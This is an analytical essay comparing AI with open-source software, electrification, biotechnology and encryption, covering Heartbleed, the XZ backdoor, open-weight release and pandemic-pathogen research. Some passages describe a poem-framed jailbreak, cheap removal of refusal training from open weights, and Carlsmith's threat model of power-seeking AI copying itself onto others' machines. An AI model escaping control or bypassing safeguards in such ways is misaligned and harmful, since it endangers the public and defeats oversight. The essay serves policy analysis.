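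Zuzanna Warso proposed a milder comparison in Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), likening the publication of an AI model to that of a handbook on how to set up a biology laboratory. On this view, the chance that a reader might make something dangerous in such a laboratory is no reason to ban the book. The comparison fits a model that repeats what textbooks contain better than one that can also explain to the reader why an experiment failed.

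### How strangers repair a program

Source code is a set of written instructions, which another program usually translates into the file a computer runs. Anyone who can program can read them and work out what each line does. Suppose a reader notices that a web server never checks the length of an incoming message. The reader reports this privately to the maintainers, who decide what goes into the official version. Somebody writes a patch, a small change to the faulty lines, and others check that it works and breaks nothing else. The maintainers publish a new version with a warning, and the people who run the program install it.

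In 2014 almost exactly this fault turned up in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted traffic for much of the web. The fault, named Heartbleed, let an attacker send a server a short message, claim it was long and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with whatever lay next to it in memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Li, Weaver and colleagues estimated that the fault exposed between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted sites.

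Parts of the story support Raymond. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) recounts that a team at Google found the fault by reading the source code. The repair took only a few lines. According to Communications of the ACM, the 500 most popular sites had all patched their servers within 48 hours.

But the fault had been in the official version for two years, where anyone could have seen it. Only one person was working on OpenSSL full-time. Most of the automated tools that search code for this kind of mistake missed it because the code was so convoluted. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the fault independently, by fuzzing, twelve days after Google did. Fuzzing means feeding a running program large amounts of malformed input to see what goes wrong, and it can work without the source code.

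Raymond's supporters can reply that his law requires enough eyeballs and that OpenSSL had too few. That is true, but this defense makes the law nearly impossible to refute, since any surviving fault could be taken as proof that too few people had looked. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin made a more useful point in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014): "What matters is that people really look". Huge numbers of people relied on OpenSSL without reading its code. After Heartbleed, an industry fund put money into the project, and Wheeler thinks things improved.

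### The XZ backdoor

Ten years later somebody deliberately put a fault into XZ, a small open-source compression program. Some versions of Linux load part of XZ when they start SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to distant servers. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack back to late 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ as "an unpaid hobby project". Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over control, and they kept pushing after he mentioned his mental health problems. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in February 2024 he or she added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in.

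Andres Freund, a programmer who said he was not a security researcher, noticed that logins on a test system were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on March 29, about five weeks after the backdoor's release. By then Debian, one of the affected versions of Linux, had gone back to an older copy of XZ. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the backdoored versions were mostly limited to test releases.

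Openness helped Freund, who needed nobody's permission to investigate. He compared the package Jia Tan had published with the project's public code and found a line that was only in the package. But openness also let Jia Tan join the project, and the discovery took some luck, because Freund might never have looked if the backdoor had run faster.

Jia Tan hid most of the XZ Utils backdoor in compressed test files, which were raw data with no source code for reviewers to read. This is the most relevant detail for AI because an open-weight model consists almost entirely of such data.

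Heartbleed and XZ cannot show whether open software is safer than closed software overall. Determining that would require counting the serious faults in comparable open and closed programs, including faults that owners of closed programs never disclosed.

### Trying to repair a file of weights

Suppose an outsider discovers that an open-weight model normally refuses to explain how to make nerve gas but will explain it if the request is written as a poem. The adviser who compared AI with Linux has to show that the steps that repaired OpenSSL would also fix this flaw.

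The fault is easy to find because thousands of people can test their own copies of the model, much as Codenomicon's engineers tested a running program. But they cannot read through the weights to see which other requests would get the same answer, and they will struggle to say where the fault came from. Nobel and colleagues mention some chatbots' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from the Nigerian English in their training text. Without that text, outsiders can only make an educated guess about the cause.

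The repair is harder because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model further on examples of refusals, which slightly changes a great many weights. Afterward, the model may refuse harmful requests written as poems but still answer those written as songs, or it may start refusing chemistry students' legitimate questions. An outsider can do the same training on a downloaded copy, but the developer can't accept the result the way Linux maintainers accept a patch, because nobody can tell from the changed weights what else the training changed in the model's behavior. Some faults also come from the original training, and correcting them properly means repeating it. Most developers don't share the data this requires. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that even with the data, often only rich companies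 and state-backed institutions have enough computing power.

Critics of open release usually stress that nobody can recall the weights afterward, and the signatories of the Microsoft letter admit this. The same is true of software such as OpenSSL. Website owners replaced their faulty copies because the fault endangered their own sites and customers. Someone who wants to make nerve gas has the opposite interest, because the fault is what makes the old copy of a model useful. That person will keep the old copy, or download the new one and train the refusals out of it, which Nobel and colleagues say a determined person can do for less than $200.

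The repair process relies on users wanting the repair, so it fails for faults that endanger other people but works much better for faults that hurt the user. A hospital whose model misreads doses will want the corrected version as badly as website operators wanted the OpenSSL patch. The hospital can also check the model's answers with ordinary software, which programmers can read and patch as usual.

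### Whether open weights count as open source

Meta called Llama open source, and many programmers objected. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms usable, it also requires the developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

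Publishing the weights alone does not meet this standard. OSPO Alliance (2025) lists Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite among the systems that fall short, and gives Pythia and OLMo, from nonprofit laboratories, as examples of open-source AI. Llama's license was also a problem. The version that Nobel and colleagues examined required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and it banned a list of uses. They think Meta could fix most of these violations by redrafting the license. The missing training data is more serious, because the older software definition requires releasing the program in the form that a programmer would want to work on.

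The drafters did not require developers to release the training data itself. All Things Open explains that European law allows developers to train on some copyrighted material that they may not share. A rule requiring developers to publish their data would also have excluded any system trained on private medical records.

Nobel and colleagues argue that without the data nobody can make a true fork, an independent version that develops in its own direction. Apple did this with software when it built the core of its operating systems on the Berkeley version of Unix. Their argument is strong but overstated, because outsiders who never see the original data can still use distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. The signatories of the 2026 letter defend distillation as part of the same tradition as open-source software.

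The definition matters to people who want to rebuild a model or check what went into it, but the security argument still fails. Even with everything published, nobody could read OLMo line by line as a programmer reads OpenSSL, because training data shapes a model through patterns and contains no instructions for a reviewer to follow. The 2026 letter carefully used "open weight" where Zuckerberg had written "open source", but it still claimed that software had shown transparency to be safer than obscurity.

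### What outsiders have done with open models

The economic part of open-source software's record applies well to AI. By Mozilla's figures, open models now account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4% of the revenue. For customers, this mostly means that open models are cheap, though Krikorian sees it as a fight over who will capture the rest of the revenue. People have posted some two million open models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and many run on a laptop.

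Outsiders have also built things that a large company might not have bothered with. According to Chatham House, more than 1,000 researchers worked together to build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization, uses open-source technology to build AI for its own language. None of this required anyone to read the weights, because a model can be adapted through further training, which costs far less than the original training.

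Defenders of open release say that safety research also depends on it. Ball points out that researchers who have the weights can examine a model's inner workings, which they cannot do through a chat window. Nonprofit researchers built Pythia partly for this purpose. A company with a closed model decides who may examine it and can keep the findings quiet. This is a strong argument for having some good open-weight models, but a weaker one for releasing the most capable models, because researchers can learn much about how such systems work from less capable ones. Some dangers, however, may appear only in the most capable models.

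The signatories also worry that a few companies will control a tool that everyone needs. Open weights help because customers can keep using a model even if its supplier changes it, but they help less than open code does. If a company stops contributing to Linux, other people have everything they need to carry on, whereas if a developer abandons an open-weight model, its users keep the old weights and have to wait for somebody else to pay for a new model. Tan and colleagues found that all the strongest and most popular open models came from rich private companies. In May 2025, people were downloading one version of Llama about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for a version of OLMo.

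Krikorian also questions how much control a closed model gives its owner. He argues that a company can cut off its own customers, but the criminals and terrorists people worry about were never its customers, and most of the labs that release the strongest open weights are outside the US government's control. This is a good argument when equally capable weights are already available, but it fails for the first release of a dangerous new ability. Before that release, anyone who wants the ability has to steal the weights or become a customer, and a company can monitor its customers and cut them off. The value of keeping a model closed therefore depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

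Three days after the letter appeared, Anthropic published a reply by Amodei, who said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. His main example, which has no parallel in the history of Linux, was a model that could help someone turn a virus into a weapon faster than anyone could produce a vaccine.

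## The view that AI is like electricity or industrialization

Amodei and the letter's signatories disagreed about who should have access to a capable AI model. Economists tend to focus more on how people use a technology once they have it, and many of them compare AI with electricity or the steam engine. They expect AI to change nearly every kind of work, but over decades, because hospitals, factories and governments will have to reorganize before they benefit much from it.

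### Why the benefits come late

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) defines such a technology by three conditions, all of which AI meets: it has uses in many industries, keeps improving, and makes other innovations more valuable.

The third condition explains the delay. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg pointed out that electric motors cut factories' energy bills and also let engineers design more efficient factories. But people had to work out the new designs and pay for the buildings.

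Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology is not enough to predict much about it. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) discuss a list of such technologies that includes the waterwheel, mass production and the laser. They worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may be too short to contain so many revolutions. The argument about timing rests mostly on one well-studied case, the switch to electric power in American factories.

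### How factories switched to electric power

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David replied a few years later that people could have said the same about electricity in 1900. He made the argument again in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, but electric motors took about four decades to supply half the mechanical power in American factories. The first three figures below come from David and the last two from David and Wright.

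| Year | Electric share of factories' mechanical power |
|---|---|
| End of the 1880s | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it, and the walls had to be strong enough to hold up the shafts. A change in one department could mean stopping the whole plant.

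Factory owners who bought electric motors changed very little at first. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* describes how they replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. Many then adopted "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Without shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, so materials moved through it faster and with less backtracking.

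Owners waited because demolishing a serviceable mill to build a better one would usually have lost them money. The price of electricity also fell slowly at first. By David's figures, it fell in real terms by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by about 7% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. In the 1920s, when money for investment was plentiful, firms built new plants designed for electricity.

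Productivity then rose sharply. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of industries. The industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital.

David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to both electrification and changes in the labor market. The First World War and the immigration laws that followed ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and workers changed jobs less often. This combination of causes makes the case less useful for forecasting, because nobody knows how large the surge would have been, or when it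 would have come, if mass immigration had continued.

David found that factories' use of the smaller motors that drove individual machines grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, relative to all mechanical power. Computers' share of the services of business equipment grew at almost the same rate, 26.4% a year, from 1979 to 1997. But he warned that such matches are probably coincidences, and that nobody can predict the future path of computers from the history of the dynamo. He concluded from electricity only that in 1990 it was too early to be disappointed in computers. A technology that spreads from 1% of factories to 2% still leaves 98% unchanged, and its biggest effect on productivity growth comes only after it has reached about half of all factories.

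### AI as a normal technology

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think treating it as a separate species or a coming superintelligence is a mistake. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

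Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into invention, innovation and adoption. A review in Jotwell illustrates the stages with legal work. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is adoption, also called diffusion. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. AI models may improve every few months, but a firm still has to decide which documents the tool may see, who checks its answers and who is liable for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect large economic and social effects to take decades.

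Slow adoption can also hold back innovation. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Developers can't find out what goes wrong with such systems until people use them. By one estimate in the slides, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text or images, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That much use would raise labor productivity by less than one percentage point.

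This argument is better than those behind most historical comparisons because it identifies what caused the delay in the old case and gives a reason to expect the same cause in the new one. A law firm might give its lawyers a chatbot but keep billing by the hour. A memo that used to take six hours would then take one, and the firm would earn less from it. Like the mill owner who bought a motor and kept the shafts, the firm would have the new technology but not the arrangements needed to profit from it.

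The strongest reply is that AI could help redesign the workplaces that use it, which an electric motor could not do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes arguments by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tom Davidson. Aschenbrenner expects future AI to adapt to each organization, solve problems with its own deployment and learn on the job. Davidson's calculations suggest that automating part of the world's mental work would speed up the automation of the rest. If they are right, the need to reorganize work would delay AI less than it delayed electricity, since the law firm, for example, could ask the AI to draw up a new way of charging clients.

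AI of this kind would remove only some causes of delay. It could make planning and training much cheaper, but the partners might still prefer an arrangement that pays them well, and a regulator might still want two years of evidence. AI may spread fastest through companies that do not exist yet, because they would have less to undo. Much of the gain in the 1920s likewise came from new plants.

### Power between states, and between companies and the state

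The same comparison leads to a different account of international rivalry. In a 2024 book, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that earlier technological revolutions favored the country whose institutions could spread the technology through the whole economy, rather than the country that pioneered it. Michael Horowitz's comparison of AI with engines has the same implication. On this account, a few months' lead in the best AI model matters less than whether a country's manufacturers, hospitals and army can use a slightly worse one. A government that believed this would spend less on winning a race to superintelligence and more on training people to use AI.

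In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) applied the comparison to the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Ben Thompson had argued for making the company submit to the government. Patel replied that AI is closer to industrialization itself than to a bomb, which does one thing. He argued that by Thompson's logic, governments during the Industrial Revolution could have seized any factory and destroyed any business that refused to obey.

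Industrialization also produced chemical weapons, aerial bombing and eventually the nuclear bomb. Patel argues that free societies dealt with these by restricting particular weapons and leaving the rest of industry alone. Patel therefore thinks the law should ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would also be unacceptable if a person carried them out. Patel also wants limits on governments. At the prices in the essay, it would cost about $30 billion a year to have AI look at a frame from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds, and Patel expects the price to fall tenfold each year.

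The history supports Patel less than this suggests. When one use of a technology could destroy a city, industrial societies controlled the ingredients as well as the use, as Congress did with nuclear weapons in 1946. Patel's rule works for harms that a society can survive and then punish. Whether it is enough for AI depends on how much damage one user could do, which the comparison with industrialization doesn't settle.

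Patel agrees that if only one organization could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and no one could catch up, that organization should not be a private company. But Patel expects many competing developers, and thinks that within a year a great many people will be able to train AI as good as today's best.

Patel expects AIs to make up 99% of the workforce, including soldiers and police, within 20 years, which is a much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Even people who accept the comparison with industrialization evidently disagree about how long the change will take.

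### Resilience, and its weak point

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience means that society can absorb an attack or accident and recover, whichever AI system was involved. For example, a hospital that keeps tested backups and can run for a week on paper is better prepared for a cyberattack, whether or not the attacker uses AI. In his slides, Narayanan pairs resilience with promoting the diffusion of AI. They also want governments to fund better evidence about AI's effects and avoid drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, those measures would worsen its ordinary harms, such as inequality.

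This advice is sensible even for people who doubt the forecast behind it, since backups are also useful if AI advances quickly. But slow adoption is much less reassuring about deliberate harm. Thousands of factories took four decades to reorganize, and a water utility also has to reorganize and satisfy regulators, but a criminal who wants to break into it does not. If large organizations adopt new technology as slowly as this view predicts, many defenders will adopt AI more slowly than some attackers. Resilience therefore has to be in place before a dangerous ability spreads, which requires more urgency than the word "normal" suggests.

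### How fast AI is advancing and spreading

People who reject the comparison most often object that AI is moving too fast for it to hold. Supporters predict a gap between what AI can do and how much it changes the economy, so evidence about AI's capabilities does not settle what its economic effects will be.

Some of the best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it.

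The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But every version of the analysis shows some acceleration, and AI's part in it is new, since dynamos did not help engineers invent better dynamos in any comparable way. This evidence is about capability, mostly on tasks with clear answers, and does not measure how much more a hospital or a builder produces.

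*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a second set of figures, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. This loss measures how well an AI model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. If the model gives probability *p* to the piece of text that actually comes next, its loss on that piece is −log *p*. A lower average loss means better prediction, and perfect prediction gives a loss of zero.

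*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code from OpenAI's own collection. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right answer rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

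On LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research producing results at once. If so, much of the sevenfold rise is delayed progress arriving together, and the rate should fall again. gw does not claim to have proved this, but the explanation is reasonable and worth ruling out before extending the trend line.

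Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Techkoll (2026), in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, reports that two broader indexes of capability do not show the same break in trend. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesize that AI models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Neither pretraining loss nor the two indexes track the economy.

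People have also adopted AI quickly. More than a billion now use it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares AI with earlier technologies by counting years from each one's first usable product. Between 39% and 45% of adults were using generative AI in its fifth and sixth years. Internet access reached the same share of households in its fifth year, personal computers in their 22nd and electric service in its 26th.

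On that count AI has spread about as fast as the internet, but the result depends heavily on the starting date. The count starts in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that few people outside the field used. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes AI's spread about twice as fast, and counting from the research breakthrough of 2012 makes it much slower.

The number of users measures neither capability nor economic effect. A mill that used one electric motor to turn its old shafts had adopted electricity too. Hours of use and changes in how firms work would be better measures, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* finds that firms have adopted AI more slowly than their workers have, as happened with electricity and the personal computer. It also cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, concentrated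 where AI replaces people's work rather than assisting with it. This early effect on a narrow group is compatible with the comparison to electricity, but it came sooner than a forecast of decades would lead most people to expect.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed

In November 2026 the two men returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They announced a research organization called STABL and placed their position on a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics ignore the bottlenecks, while other people see the bottlenecks clearly but want to protect existing institutions from change. The three want to take both the technology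 and the bottlenecks seriously.

In their new essay, they keep the 2025 essay's central claim that human and organizational change, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace. They also keep resilience, which they call the most neglected defense. The clearest change concerns AI that automates AI research. In 2025 they rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and saw no need to look beyond them, but measuring progress toward such automation is now the first item on their research agenda. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and put more weight on reforming institutions.

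Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and skeptics answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds a drug. Kapoor and colleagues think the skeptics are right about the trials but end their analysis too early, and they ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make testing faster. This improves on the 2025 position because it treats the delay as something people can shorten. It also makes the forecast less certain, since the history of electricity will be a poor guide to the timing if reformers succeed.

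They still doubt that AI can do research on its own. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents had produced, and they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The tests are good evidence that AI could not fully automate research at the time, but weaker evidence against acceleration. AI can run experiments for researchers even if it can't write an acceptable paper alone, and METR found that it was already speeding up research in which people took part.

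### What would count against the comparison

Supporters of this comparison can explain almost any disappointing productivity figure by saying that it is still early, and can dismiss any new ability as capability rather than practical impact. To test the comparison, they have to say in advance what evidence would count against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Makrehchi proposes signs that would indicate a break with the past. Two of the signs are AI systems substantially improving their own training without human oversight, and labor markets, schools and courts being overwhelmed within months when they would normally adapt over years. METR's findings are a step toward the first sign but don't meet it, because Anthropic's researchers were still involved.

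A more direct test would measure the cause of the delay, which is the time firms take to change their staffing, contracts and order of work after they get a capable AI system. If that takes ten years, as it might have with motors, the comparison holds. If firms that let AI plan the reorganization finish in six months, the cause of electricity's delay no longer applies, whatever the national statistics show that year.

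Productivity statistics would matter later, mainly for showing where growth appeared. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished productivity growth that rises like yeast, across the whole economy, from growth that comes up like mushrooms, in scattered places for unrelated reasons. David and Wright found that growth in the 1920s was like yeast. A boom limited to software and a few other industries would be compatible with the comparison to electricity, since some users always adopt early. But if hospitals, builders and local governments all showed gains on the scale of the 1920s by 2030, AI would have done within a decade of ChatGPT's release what took electricity four decades, and the forecast of slow change would be wrong.

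## The view that AI is like biotechnology, encryption or other dual-use technologies

Dual-use technologies have both beneficial and harmful uses, often civilian and military. People often compare AI to them if they worry that somebody might use it to do something like start an epidemic, but find nuclear weapons too narrow a comparison. The slow spread of electric motors gives little guidance about that kind of risk. In biology, a scientist who learns how a virus spreads through the air can use the finding to design a vaccine or a weapon. Most people who want that knowledge are civilians with good reasons, so a government cannot simply keep it secret.

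An attacker can also lack the necessary knowledge. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighborhood. The cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but it had grown a strain used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. A capable AI model might have helped the cult find its mistake, which is why researchers now run trials to measure how much such models help novices with biology.

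In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that it is "like all these examples, and none of them." People looking for a middle case usually choose encryption or genetic engineering.

### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, combined genes from the bacterium *E. coli* with SV40, a monkey virus that carries tumor genes. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, worried about what would happen if such DNA got into living *E. coli*, since the bacterium lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off the next experiment.

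*Trust in Science* describes a letter that Berg and ten other scientists published in July 1974, asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of work. One was making self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins. The other was joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause.

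The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976, which gave each type of experiment two ratings. The first specified the physical precautions, from ordinary good practice at P1 to airlocks, protective clothing and an exit shower at P4. The second specified how weak the bacteria had to be. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to test the strain by feeding it to animals.

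The weakened strain was a clever precaution because a bacterium that escaped would still be weakened. The closest equivalent in an AI model is its training to refuse dangerous requests, which is easy to remove from a downloaded copy.

Congress passed no law to enforce the guidelines, but NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw the money. Biologists were also already used to taking advice from its committees. No funder has that kind of power over AI research, because the leading developers are companies spending their investors' money.

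Asilomar's reputation rests partly on luck. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that the people who had thought the work harmless were right. NIH loosened the rules within a few years. The episode is good evidence that scientists can agree to pause and consider the risks of their work, but poor evidence that voluntary rules can contain a serious danger, because the danger turned out to be very small.

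Berg doubted that the method would work again. In 1974 the researchers with the most to lose issued the warning, and they settled the matter before an organized opposition formed. He thought that later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, involved too much money and too many irreconcilable moral views. Gene editing supports his doubts. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos, defying his country's rules and other scientists' public warnings. Some researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the children had been born.

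AI researchers have tried to copy Asilomar anyway. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017 and in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Vermeer observes that even many of the signatories ignored the pause. Blue and Hogan (2024) object to the method, in which experts invite one another to a meeting and write rules for everyone else. That objection would matter more if people had followed the rules. The AI pause failed for reasons Berg would have recognized, since the developers were competing for a great deal of money and disagreed about what the danger was.

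### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The biologists at Asilomar discussed accidents and left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Vermeer likewise does not count the genetic engineering of that period as dual-use and treats biological weapons as a separate subject. That separation became hard to maintain in 2011, when Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

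A US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year. Meanwhile the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, and both journals published them in 2012. The government stopped funding similar experiments on influenza and two other viruses in 2014, then resumed in 2017 with a special review of each project. President Trump ordered another halt in 2025.

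Supporters of the research say it shows health officials which mutations to look for in wild birds and lets vaccine makers start work earlier. Critics fear that a terrorist could follow the published method or that a laboratory worker could catch the virus and take it home. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing such work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a roughly 1% to 10% chance of starting one. Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions made the risk far lower.

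The two sides had the same papers and worked in neighboring fields, but their estimates of the risk differed by more than a factor of a thousand. People deciding whether to release an AI model have less evidence, because they have no equivalent of laboratories' records of past infections among staff. The journal editors could also have removed a few pages of methods and published the rest. AI developers mostly lack that option, because nobody knows how to remove one dangerous ability so cleanly from a finished model's weights.

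### AI as an engineered virus

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI systems that might seek power in ways their makers never intended. He thinks a system that could copy itself and use whatever power it gained to get more is better compared to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory than to a bridge that fails or a rocket that explodes. The damage from a bridge or rocket failure is limited and stays where it is, while an escaped virus gets harder to contain as it spreads.

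Carlsmith's main concern is how engineers learn. Aircraft became safe partly because people studied many crashes, but nobody could learn to store a virus safely in this way if one escape might kill almost everyone. He says that such a storage facility should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, which no one requires of a bridge, and he finds the record of the most secure biological laboratories and nuclear plants "very far from comforting".

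The argument sets a standard of care for AI systems that would seek power and could get it. It gives no reason to think developers will build such systems, which Carlsmith argues separately.

Parts of the comparison also apply to AI models that only do what people ask. One escaped copy of a virus or of a model's weights can become millions. A careless employee can lose control of either, and such an accident can be as serious as an attack. A small group might also do enormous harm with a dangerous virus or with an AI model that could help make one.

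But a virus copies itself inside its hosts and evolves on its own, whereas a model's weights do nothing until somebody runs them on hardware. The largest models need expensive chips and plenty of electricity, and whoever controls the hardware can switch it off. Carlsmith mentions the danger that an AI system good at breaking into computers could copy itself onto other people's machines, which would narrow this difference. It would still need machines powerful enough to run it, and their owners might notice.

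People's attitudes also make AI harder to contain than a virus. Almost everyone wants to be rid of a virus, so they cooperate with doctors, at least for a while. But many people would want to keep a useful AI model running, and some would hide their copies from anyone who tried to take them away.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the United States, it was almost entirely a government activity until the 1970s. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the recipient's private key can unlock it. This let strangers exchange secrets without first meeting to agree on a key, as banks and online shops would later need to do.

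The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was dismayed. By Vermeer's account, it tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. It then warned an engineering society that a conference on cryptography would break the rules on arms exports, which led to bad press and hearings in Congress. Finally, in 1979, it began talks with the academics. These produced an agreement on limited security review of new research, which worked for a while.

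Over the next two decades the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Netscape, which made an early web browser, could offer foreigners only a version with 40-bit keys instead of 128-bit ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper trying them one at a time would need 2<sup>88</sup> (about 300 trillion trillion) times as many attempts against the longer key, while the user would hardly notice the difference.

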